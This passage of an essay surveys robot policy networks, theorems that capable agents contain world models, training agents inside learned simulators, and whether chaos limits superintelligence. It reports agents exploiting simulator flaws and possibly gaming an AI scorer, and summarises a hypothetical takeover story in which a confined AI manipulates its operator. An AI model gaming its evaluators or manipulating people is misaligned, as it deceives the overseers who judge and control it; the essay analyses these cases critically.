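A VLA also goes from observation to action without comparing simulated futures. It typically produces a short sequence of movements, and then the robot looks again. Unlike Herbert, it learns its behaviour from large numbers of demonstrations, so one network can do many jobs.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 policy network in 30 homes where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed, and that Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted any safety intervention as a failure. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials. A network with the same design and task training, but no pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. The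 company reported these results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

A long task can fail often even when each step is reliable. If a robot had a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, it would clear the room 56% of the time. At 84% per toy, it would do so only 9% of the time. A modest difference in handling could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Figure found, even if neither network planned better than the other.

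Factory work repeats the same few movements in a familiar place. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's earlier robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It ran for about 1,250 hours, an average of one part roughly every 50 seconds. These totals don't show how often it failed or needed help.

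Physical Intelligence released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. In *π0.7* (2026), the company claims that the model shows the first signs of being able to recombine skills to solve new problems. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded t-shirts in 80% of attempts on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The company says experienced human operators did about as well when they first controlled that robot.

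People still do much of the long-range planning for π0.7. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said that the model can't yet carry out a command such as "make me some toast" unless someone talks it through the steps. In an early air-fryer experiment, success rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. A small world model also helps by generating images of the next subgoal while the robot works. The policy uses these images as goals, as V-JEPA 2 did with photographs, but no person has to take them.

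Results on other long tasks depend heavily on how they are scored. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that its robot scored 86.6% at cleaning a table, but the score counts completed steps over ten trials, so it is not comparable with Figure's. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports each stage separately. It adds a text memory to π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence. In a simulated package-sorting task, the robot managed the first placement in every run, the second in 37.5% and all four in 12.5%. In a task that required turning on a radio, it reached the radio in every run but picked it up in only 30% and pressed the button in 10%. The robot evidently could find its way to the radio, and failed mostly at handling it.

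Explicit planning above the VLA can help. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chose among several specialised VLAs, followed their progress and replanned when something changed. On three tasks with a real arm, success rose from 16.7% to 58.3% with the same data and computing power, though some of that gain may come from the specialised VLAs rather than the planning. A planner is also not enough by itself. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with explicit planning on long household tasks. Even the best models reached 59% of the individual goals but completed only 16% of the full tasks.

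### What a general agent must know

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) seem to support Brooks, but their networks may have learned a lot about how objects behave. Richens and colleagues proved that any sufficiently general agent must have learned this, whatever its design or training.

In their setting, an agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose *depth*, $n$, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer.

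The agent doesn't have to be perfect. *Regret* measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy, and the theorem requires that for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success}) \;\geq\; (1 - \delta)\, P_{\text{best}}(\text{success})$$

If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent sees the whole state. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the theorem doesn't apply where irreversible accidents are possible, such as a robot breaking a cup beyond repair.

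Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and see which action it chooses can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a robot's push has a 30% chance of moving a cup onto a coaster, and an experimenter wants to find this number. She tells the robot to push the cup ten times from the same starting position and gives it two ways to succeed. Either at most $r$ pushes put the cup on the coaster, or more than $r$ do. The robot must commit to one of these alternatives with its first action.

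With $r = 2$, the chance of "at most two" is 38%, so the best choice is "more than two". With $r = 3$, the chance of "at most three" is 65%, so the best choice becomes "at most three". If the robot always chooses correctly, a switch at $r = 3$ puts the probability between about 26% and 35%. If the goal involves a hundred pushes, the switch comes at $r = 30$ and narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%. The experimenter only needs the robot's first choice for each goal, so the robot never has to make the pushes.

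An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ is then at most

$$\lvert \hat{P} - P \rvert \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table shows this bound for $\delta = 0.1$.

| Goal depth | Largest error for a 30% outcome | Largest error for a 0.1% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
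| 101 | 6.8 | 0.47 |
| 10,001 | 0.68 | 0.047 |

An agent that can handle deeper goals must have a more accurate model, but the bound on the model's error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. The bound is also larger relative to the probability when an outcome is rare. Consider an outcome with a 0.1% probability, which for a robot might be a dangerous slip. At a depth of 101, the bound is almost five times that probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows the outcome can happen.

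Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, because Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one need not contain a world model. For example, a robot choosing between two pushes needs to know only which is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether their chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal those probabilities. Brooks's robots and simple feedback controllers are close to this kind of agent.

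Today's robots fall well short of the regret condition. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it fails, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but the recovered model was still accurate on average if average regret was low. This is encouraging for the method, though a kitchen has far more than 20 states. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent across the set of goals, a false model of the environment can fit its behaviour as well as the true one. Figure's 56% on three chores therefore doesn't guarantee that Helix 2.5 contains an accurate model of a home.

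Another objection is that useful general agents may not need to be good at the particular goals in the proof. A robot could be excellent at housework but terrible at judging whether more than 30 of 100 pushes would succeed. Richens and colleagues use only a small set of these goals and think other sets of tasks would probably work too, but they leave finding them to future work.

### When the agent can't see everything

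A robot rarely observes the whole state, and Richens and colleagues did not resolve the case of partial observation. Three papers in 2026 addressed it, and their results differ because their definitions of success differ.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) keeps goals that refer to the true state, even though the agent can't see it. A version of the theorem still holds if $\delta$ is below one half. The proof relies on an odd strategy in which the agent moves at random. With unlimited time, it will eventually make the required pushes from the right position and so reach the goal, even if it can't tell when this happens. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it decides which alternative is more likely.

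If the goals refer to observations instead, the result can fail. In Cifuentes's extreme example, every state looks the same, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know how the states change. He also notes that penalising delay might make the theorem false. His extension is mathematically sound, but few people would want a robot to have the kind of competence it covers.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent has to remember. His agents bet on what they would observe after a given series of actions, and he requires only that their average regret be low. The tiger problem shows why meeting this requirement takes memory. Suppose one agent has heard two growls from the left, and another has heard three from the right and then one from the left. Both last heard a growl from the left, but the probability that the tiger is there is 97% in the first case and 3% in the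 second. An agent that remembers only the latest growl has to bet the same way in both cases, so it wins half its bets on average, instead of the 97% it could have won by remembering the earlier growls too.

Low regret therefore requires a memory that works somewhat like a belief state. This memory doesn't necessarily reveal the environment's hidden processes, since different ones can produce the same observations. Simple bets also show only whether the agent considers an outcome more or less likely than not. To recover the actual probabilities, Nayebi has the agent compare each outcome with lotteries of known odds.

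Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in one of several environments without knowing which. If two of these environments require different actions in the same visible situation, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store information that distinguishes them.

A good choice of action can reduce how much a robot needs to know about the world. When pushed at a height of 20 centimetres, the wall slides on a slippery floor and tips over on a rough one. A robot that can push only at that height must learn which kind of floor it is on and remember it, but it doesn't need the exact coefficient of friction. A robot that can push near the floor doesn't even need to know the kind of floor, because a low push works on both. Yamin and colleagues state formally that an agent need not distinguish two environments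 when one action works well in both.

### Having a model and planning with it

The theorems support the claim that a capable agent contains a world model, but only for agents that meet their conditions. This claim is easily confused with the claims that the agent uses the model to plan and that it plans far ahead, which the theorems don't support. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show what the agent uses the model for. Someone could work out the rules of multiplication from a multiplication table, but a person who looks up 7 × 8 in the table doesn't multiply anything. Similarly, a policy trained in simulation could contain the results of many calculations about the world without performing any when it acts.

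An agent without a search algorithm may still be planning. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), cited by Richens and colleagues, studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, without an explicit world model. They found evidence that the network had learned to form and revise plans internally. A VLA's architecture alone therefore doesn't show whether it plans. Researchers would have to examine its internal workings or test it on tasks where the move that looks best now leads to failure later.

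An agent can plan by looking only one action ahead, as V-JEPA 2's planner did. A deep goal doesn't necessarily require a long planning horizon either, since a robot can complete a hundred subgoals in order by dealing with each one as it comes. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, only the first decision is difficult. Their result that deeper goals require a more accurate model therefore doesn't mean that a capable agent must simulate long sequences of actions.

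### When planning pays for animals

Planning takes time and effort, so it is worthwhile only where it leads to better choices than a quick reaction would. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated encounters between predators and prey that rely on sight. Planning gave a significant advantage on land but not in water. The advantage was greatest in landscapes like savanna, where open ground alternates with clusters of cover.

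Fish and land animals differ in how far they can see. Water blocks so much light that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, as *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains. Fish have a very fast escape response that suits these conditions. On land, an animal can see at least a hundred times as far. If a predator approaches at 5 metres per second, prey that first sees it 2 metres away has 0.4 seconds to respond, while prey that first sees it 200 metres away has 40 seconds, long enough to compare several escape routes.

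Patchy landscapes favour planning more than open ones, and seeing a long way doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that on bare ground the predator can also see every move, so the prey can do little except run. Where cover is patchy, the prey can spot the predator early and choose among routes that hide or expose it at different points. In dense vegetation, neither animal sees the other until they are close. The simulations show where planning would help, but they can't establish that land animals evolved the ability for this reason.

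A robot folding towels on a clear table can see a bad fold and try again, so it has less to gain from planning. Planning should help more when the robot has to take a cup from behind a stack of glasses, because it can see the stack before it moves and may knock the glasses over if it reaches in from the wrong side.

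## Can practice in simulated worlds produce open-ended competence?

A robot taking a cup from behind a stack of glasses can plan a route on the spot or learn beforehand which routes tend to work. Practising on real glasses is slow and breaks a lot of them, so researchers often train a policy in a simulator. Some expect that enough practice in enough different simulated worlds would produce an agent that keeps learning new skills.

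### Training in imagination

When the simulator is a learned world model, researchers call this practice *training in imagination*. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. The basic cycle has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment (which may be a video game) and records its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A world model learns from these recordings to predict the next observation and reward.
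3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy chooses actions and the world model predicts the results. These rollouts need no contact with the real environment.
4. The training procedure adjusts the policy towards actions that did well in the rollouts. The agent then returns to the real environment, where new recordings help to correct the model.

A rollout is usually too short to show everything an action leads to, so the agent also learns a value function. Dreamer 4, the agent that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), works backwards from the end of each rollout. In slightly simplified notation, it estimates the total reward from step $t$ onwards as

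$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda\,R_{t+1}\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the value function's estimate, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the rollout gets relative to the value function. If $R_t$ is higher than $v_t$, the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. If $R_t$ is lower, training makes it less likely.

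Dreamer 4 also keeps a copy of an earlier policy that imitates human players, and training penalises the new policy for straying far from it. This probably limits model exploitation too, since the world model was trained on human play and should be most accurate for similar behaviour.

### Searching in advance

A planner has to search again for every decision, and V-JEPA 2's planner took 16 seconds to choose each hand movement. Experienced Minecraft players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. At 16 seconds per action, a planner would need more than four days to find one.

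A policy trained in imagination doesn't search when it acts, because it compared good and bad actions during training. Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips to train their models, but a single graphics processor can run the trained world model at the speed of the game. Searching during training makes sense for tasks that come up often, but less sense for a task that comes up once. A planner can start working towards a new goal as soon as it receives a photograph of it, whereas a policy must already have practised with goals of that kind.

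Training in imagination also doesn't remove the exponential growth of search. If only one path in a billion leads to a reward, the imagined trials still have to find that path, and the value function can't help until they do. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem by starting from recordings of people who had already found many of the rewards.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To reach a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, and then do the same with iron. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human recordings or a curriculum. Every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. DreamerV3 used simplified commands, so it could craft a tool without using a mouse to navigate menus.

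Dreamer 4 uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard, but it couldn't play the game during training and learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Hafner and colleagues chose this setting because running a partly trained robot in the real world is often unsafe.

Dreamer 4's finished policy played 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The vision-language model Gemma 3, fine-tuned to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially at the harder milestones.

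People still did part of the long-range planning for Dreamer 4. It learned 20 separate tasks, and during the test it followed a fixed list that set which one to attempt next on the way to a diamond. The discount factor helps explain why it needed the list. With $\gamma = 0.997$ per step and 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a reward 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing.

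In a separate test of the world model, a person played inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4's model, compared with five in an earlier model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model can refer back to only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. Such a model may be good enough for practising chopping down a tree, but for practising running a farm, it would have to keep track of what the player planted.

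### Learned simulators for robots and cars

*DayDreamer*, a 2022 project by Philipp Wu and colleagues, ran the whole four-step cycle on physical robots. A four-legged robot began on its back and, with no earlier practice in a simulator, learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then started pushing it, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly. The model learned from the robot's own movements, so it could pick up the properties of that particular body and floor. The result is therefore convincing for walking but provides little evidence about a robot that needs many skills in many places.

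Developers of driving systems have large stores of video to train them on. In 2025 comma.ai described training a driving policy inside a learned world model and using the policy in a driver-assistance system. A human driver supervises that system, so its use on real roads doesn't show that the policy could drive alone. Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised model for driving simulation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* (2026). Developers could use a generated simulator to train driving systems for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, provided the other simulated road users behave realistically.

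### Worlds made to order

The Dreamer agents learn a model of one environment at a time. Genie generates a new environment from a written description, so in principle an agent could practise in any number of them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its memory of what a place looked like lasts up to a minute. They list its narrow range of actions as one limitation. Hafner and colleagues say that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" command, so an agent can practise finding a shelf but not taking a glass from it.

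Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). In one research experiment, a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, which would let developers rehearse a task before trying it on a real robot. But two minutes of consistent simulation is too short to practise cleaning a kitchen. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* (2026) also warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation.

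The most detailed test of an agent in Genie's worlds comes from *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing video games. It sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. Its training covered seven commercial games and three research environments. Gemini models without this training succeeded at only 3% to 7% of the tasks in these environments.

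SIMA 2 could also complete some tasks in games it had not been trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of a sample of tasks on their first attempt. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into this comparison, because people and agents often failed for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while agents explored poorly. Although SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, its underlying model, Gemini, had learned about the game from its general training data.

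SIMA 2 then practised without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model used the video to score each attempt out of 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on these scored attempts.

In ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village, SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice on its own, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced players. However, a Gemini model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from SIMA 2 learning what that model rewards. That explanation fits a second test less well. When a person gave instructions for progressing through the game, the practised agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

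SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores on these tasks often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. This shows that practice in generated worlds can transfer to other generated worlds. Most of the tasks involved finding the way to something, and the experiment did not include a physical robot.

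### What counts as open-ended?

Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024. A system is open-ended, from the point of view of an observer, if it produces a sequence of outputs that stays both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen the first $t$ outputs and tries to predict output number $T$, and let $\ell(t, T)$ be the expected error. The outputs are novel if, however much the observer has seen, some later outputs will always be harder to predict:

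$$\text{for every } t \text{ and } T > t, \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \ell(t, T') > \ell(t, T)$$

They are learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps:

$$\ell(t', T) < \ell(t, T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

A pinball machine fails the second condition because an observer who has watched a thousand games still can't predict where the next ball will end up. A machine that works through a fixed list of chess openings fails the first, because the observer eventually learns the list.

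The definition depends on the observer, so a system can be open-ended to a beginner and predictable to an expert. It doesn't require the outputs to be useful. Because it concerns a sequence that never ends, researchers can't prove with a finite experiment that a system meets it, and can only check whether the system has stopped producing novelty so far.

Dreamer 4 doesn't meet the definition because it learns 20 fixed tasks from a fixed set of recordings. Genie can surprise a user for a long time, but much of the novelty comes from the user's prompts. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't stay novel forever, since an observer could eventually learn everything it produces. They do count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because its play, though limited to Go, kept surprising experts, and they could learn from it.

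SIMA 2's practice loop comes closest to a general one, because it can invent tasks and score them without a person. The loop produced improvement in the published experiments, which cover one game and a set of navigation tasks, but they are too short to show whether its tasks would stay novel.

### What practice can add

The case for simulated practice begins with its variety. An agent that practises in only one kitchen can rely on where the cupboards are, but across a million different kitchens it has to learn how to look for them. Xing and colleagues add that different environments share many mechanisms, and suggest that a scuba diver's experience of moving underwater would help on the moon. That experience could also mislead, because water slows every movement and the moon has no air to do so, and the diver would have to unlearn some of what worked underwater.

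Training on varied tasks wastes effort if most of them are far too easy or far too hard. An *automatic curriculum* selects tasks that the agent is just beginning to manage. SIMA 2's task-setting model can do this by proposing more tasks that use the skills on which the agent scores poorly. In ASKA, this helped the agent learn to use a crafting menu quite unlike those in its training games. Such a curriculum also gives the agent new goals, whereas a planner that needs a photograph of its goal depends on someone to supply one.

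Critics reply that a simulator contains only what its designers or its data put into it. Information theory makes part of this objection precise. Let $W$ be an unknown fact about the real world, such as how slippery a certain floor is. Let $D$ be the data that developers used to build the simulator, and $S$ all the experience that the simulator generates. If $S$ depends on the world only through $D$, then

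$$I(W; S) \leq I(W; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A billion simulated steps across the floor can't reveal more about its friction than the original data did.

This limit applies to facts about the world, not to skill in using them. AlphaZero became far stronger at Go than any person by practising with only the rules, which fit on a page. Simulated practice can therefore make an agent highly skilled wherever the simulator already contains the relevant rules. If the simulator lacks them, someone has to take measurements in the physical environment.

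Hafner and colleagues found an example of the effect of missing data in Minecraft, which has an ordinary landscape and two stranger regions, the Nether and the End. A model trained without any footage of the Nether generated it poorly. When the researchers added videos of both regions without any record of the players' actions, the model achieved 76% of the improvement in image accuracy that a full record would have given. It could predict the effects of familiar actions in a region for which it had no action records, but only after training on video of that region.

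*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the variety of physical experience in the training data limits how well any system can generalise. It points out that a fixed dataset may lack the rare faults that matter most for safety. An agent can raise this limit by collecting new data, as DayDreamer's robot did when the researchers started pushing it, but the robot then learns only at the speed of the real world and falls in the process.

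### From a simulated hand to a real one

Even when a simulator contains the right rules, a policy that depends on its small inaccuracies can fail outside it. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game *Doom*. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably. The agent then survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

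Robotics researchers use a similar remedy, *domain randomisation*. They vary the simulator's friction, masses, delays, lighting and other properties between practice sessions, so the policy can't rely on any exact value. For example, a wall pushed 20 centimetres above the floor slides if the coefficient of friction is 0.2 and tips over if it is 0.3. If the policy practises only at 0.2, pushing at this height never tips the wall over, so practice doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. If the coefficient varies between 0.1 and 0.5, the wall will sometimes fall over during practice, and the policy can learn to push lower.

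OpenAI measured the benefit of randomisation in 2018 with a robot hand that turned a block to a series of target positions. The median trial reached the cap of 50 successful turns in a row in simulation, and 13 on the real hand. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero on the real hand.

In 2019 OpenAI used an automatic curriculum to choose the randomisation. Training began in a single version of the simulator. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range of some property, such as the object's size, the program widened the range. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. In ten trials in all, it completed 60% of those that needed 15 turns of the cube and 20% of the hardest ones. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to handle the cube.

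The hand also coped to some extent with disturbances it had never practised, such as a rubber glove and two fingers tied together. This supports the claim that varied practice produces more than memorised cases. But the hand needed an enormous amount of practice for a single object, and it still dropped the cube most of the time on the hardest trials.

Randomisation works only if the real world lies within or close to the range of the simulations. A simulator that models every object as rigid won't prepare a policy to handle a sponge, however widely it varies mass and friction. Real measurements can fill some of these gaps. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone, Swift, in a simulator that they had corrected with data from real flights. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races took place on a known track, where the designers could measure the simulator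 errors that mattered. Nobody can measure these errors in advance for every task an open-ended agent might take up.

### Do video models obey physics?

Randomisation is harder to apply to a video generator than to a hand-built simulator. An engineer can change the coefficient of friction in a simulator, but a video generator usually has no such setting. A user can ask for a wet floor or a heavier box, but the model may change how the scene looks without changing how the objects move. If the model makes the same physical mistake in every world, an agent will learn that mistake no matter how many worlds it practises in.

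Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) tested whether video generators predict physical events accurately. They filmed real events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, and asked the models to continue the clips. A score of 100% meant matching the real event as closely as a second filming of it would. The best model scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos in the test but had the lowest physics score, which shows that appearance can be a poor guide to physical accuracy. These models are now about two years old, so current ones may do better.

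In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues investigated why such models fail by training video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes, governed by known laws. The models were almost perfect on situations like those in training, but in unfamiliar ones they often copied the most similar training example instead of applying the law. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square as it moved. Larger models and more data of the same kind didn't fix this, although training on more varied combinations helped. These results favour training on varied data. They also suggest that a generated world is least reliable where it differs most from the training data, which is where an open-ended agent would most need practice.

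Models trained on a narrower domain can do better. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot videos, and a person could then steer the imagined robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl and press a ball onto a plate. The researchers describe the physics as accurate, but these examples are demonstrations, and nobody trained a policy in this model and tried it on a real robot.

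### Unfamiliar puzzles without a body

AI systems have recently improved very quickly at a kind of task that looks open-ended. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

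This weakens one version of the argument against simulated practice, that AI systems can't cope with rules they haven't met before. It doesn't show that the same systems could learn to use an unfamiliar kitchen. In the puzzles, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses from a few exact commands, with unlimited time to think before each one. Commands do exactly what the rules prescribe, so the player can rely on any rule it has found. A failed attempt does little harm because the game can start again.

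A robot in a kitchen has to estimate where the cup is, and its hand never goes exactly where the controller sends it. A grip that works on a dry glass may fail on a wet one, and a dropped glass stays broken. Reasoning about rules is a different ability from moving well. Even in video games, where falls do no damage, an ordinary Gemini Pro model succeeded at only 7% of SIMA 2's tasks, and success improved when DeepMind trained a Gemini model on human play. Newer models would probably do better, and a system that is good at ARC-AGI-3 might make a good planner for a robot that already has reliable skills. The planner could decide to test whether a cupboard door slides or swings, but the robot would still need a hand that can open it.

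## Do these limits cap what a far more intelligent system could do?

No improvement in hardware or intelligence would let a robot predict a pinball's path a hundred bounces ahead, though a robot that fails to open a cupboard door may only need a better hand. Some researchers conclude that such chaos limits what even a far more intelligent system could achieve. Most of their critics accept the limit on prediction but dispute how much it matters.

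### The case for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at almost everything. By "superintelligence" they mean a system with unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one. Their argument has four steps:

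1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially, and nobody can remove all of it, because thermal noise and quantum effects remain even with perfect instruments.
2. Therefore no intelligence can reliably make most predictions about such a system beyond a limited time.
3. Doing well at many tasks requires plans that depend on predictions.
4. Therefore, where success depends on predicting chaotic motion, skill has a ceiling, and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

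The first two steps are well supported, but the time limit varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares systems by their Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos hardly restricts predictions on a human timescale. For chaotic activity in networks of neurons, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. That is a little too strict, because the prediction horizon also depends on the initial error. A copy accurate to one part in a million would match the original for about 14 Lyapunov times, which is still only seconds.

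Heninger and Johnson qualify their conclusion by saying that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability, and that intelligence remains useful even in chaotic domains. People can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, and a superintelligence might do this better or find patterns they have missed. Other chaotic systems are harder to predict because their statistics also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson also admit that it is hard to prove anything about the messy systems people care about most. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but they call the role of chaos in the whole brain an unsolved question.

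The argument is strongest against plans that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person he meets, and a long chain of events leads to factories that the AI can use to kill everyone. No intelligence could calculate such a chain, because chaos would make some step in it unpredictable. But AI Impacts says few people's worries about AI depend on this kind of plan.

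### How experts play pinball

Heninger chose pinball to show how "chaos theory imposes some limits on the skill of an arbitrary intelligence". Atom-sized uncertainty makes the ball's path unpredictable after about 12 bounces among the disks. Yet some people are far better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the board by aiming at ramps that score many points and return the ball to the flippers.

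Extra skill helps far more in this part of the game than it does among the disks. Suppose each shot has the same chance of coming back under control, independent of the other shots. A player who succeeds 99% of the time averages 99 good shots before the first miss, and one who succeeds 99.9% of the time averages 999. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times as long. Among the disks, measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely adds about four bounces to the forecast.

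Expert play therefore undermines the third step of the argument, at least for pinball, but not the limit on prediction. Playing well requires some prediction, but not of the chaotic part. AI Impacts uses pinball as an example of a task that no intelligent being could do well, yet concedes that an AI could beat people by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic areas. That is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on the score.

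A game's designer can respond by making chaos harder to avoid. On some pinball machines, a ramp releases extra balls after the player has used it a few times, which Heninger guesses is an attempt to bring the chaos back. Opponents in business or war have the same incentive to force a stronger player into situations that nobody can predict. How much the limits on prediction matter therefore depends on whether the agent can avoid such situations.

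*Applications of Chaos* (2024) notes that chaos theory can help engineers recognise that a proposed method can't work and explain this to their boss. They can rarely be certain that a physical system is chaotic, but they can study the equations behind a proposed solution, and reality is unlikely to be simpler than those equations. A more intelligent system could use such results to avoid wasting effort on impossible forecasts.

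### Changing the machine

An agent may also be able to change the system instead of forecasting it. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists dozens of ways to get or fake a high score without predicting how the ball will bounce. A cheat could steer a magnetic ball from outside the machine, block the gaps with nylon thread, reprogram the scoring chip, or bribe the owner to add a name to the high-score table. The page uses these examples to illustrate the limits of claims that chaos makes an arbitrarily high score impossible.

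These tricks replace the original game, which remains unpredictable, with an easier one, much as a feedback controller replaces a long forecast with a series of short ones. People often do this. AI Impacts notes that traffic could become chaotic, and that city planners try to prevent this by keeping it flowing smoothly. A government that can't forecast which coastal town a hurricane will hit in ten years can still stop subsidising new houses on the coast.

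This reply makes the ceiling less important in practice only where the agent has enough power over the system. Changing a pinball machine takes access to the machine, and changing a coastline takes money, workers and permission. Other people may also notice the change and reverse it. If many people watch a market and correct disturbances, one trader's small push may have no lasting effect, however cleverly she chose it.

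### Does the argument prove too much?

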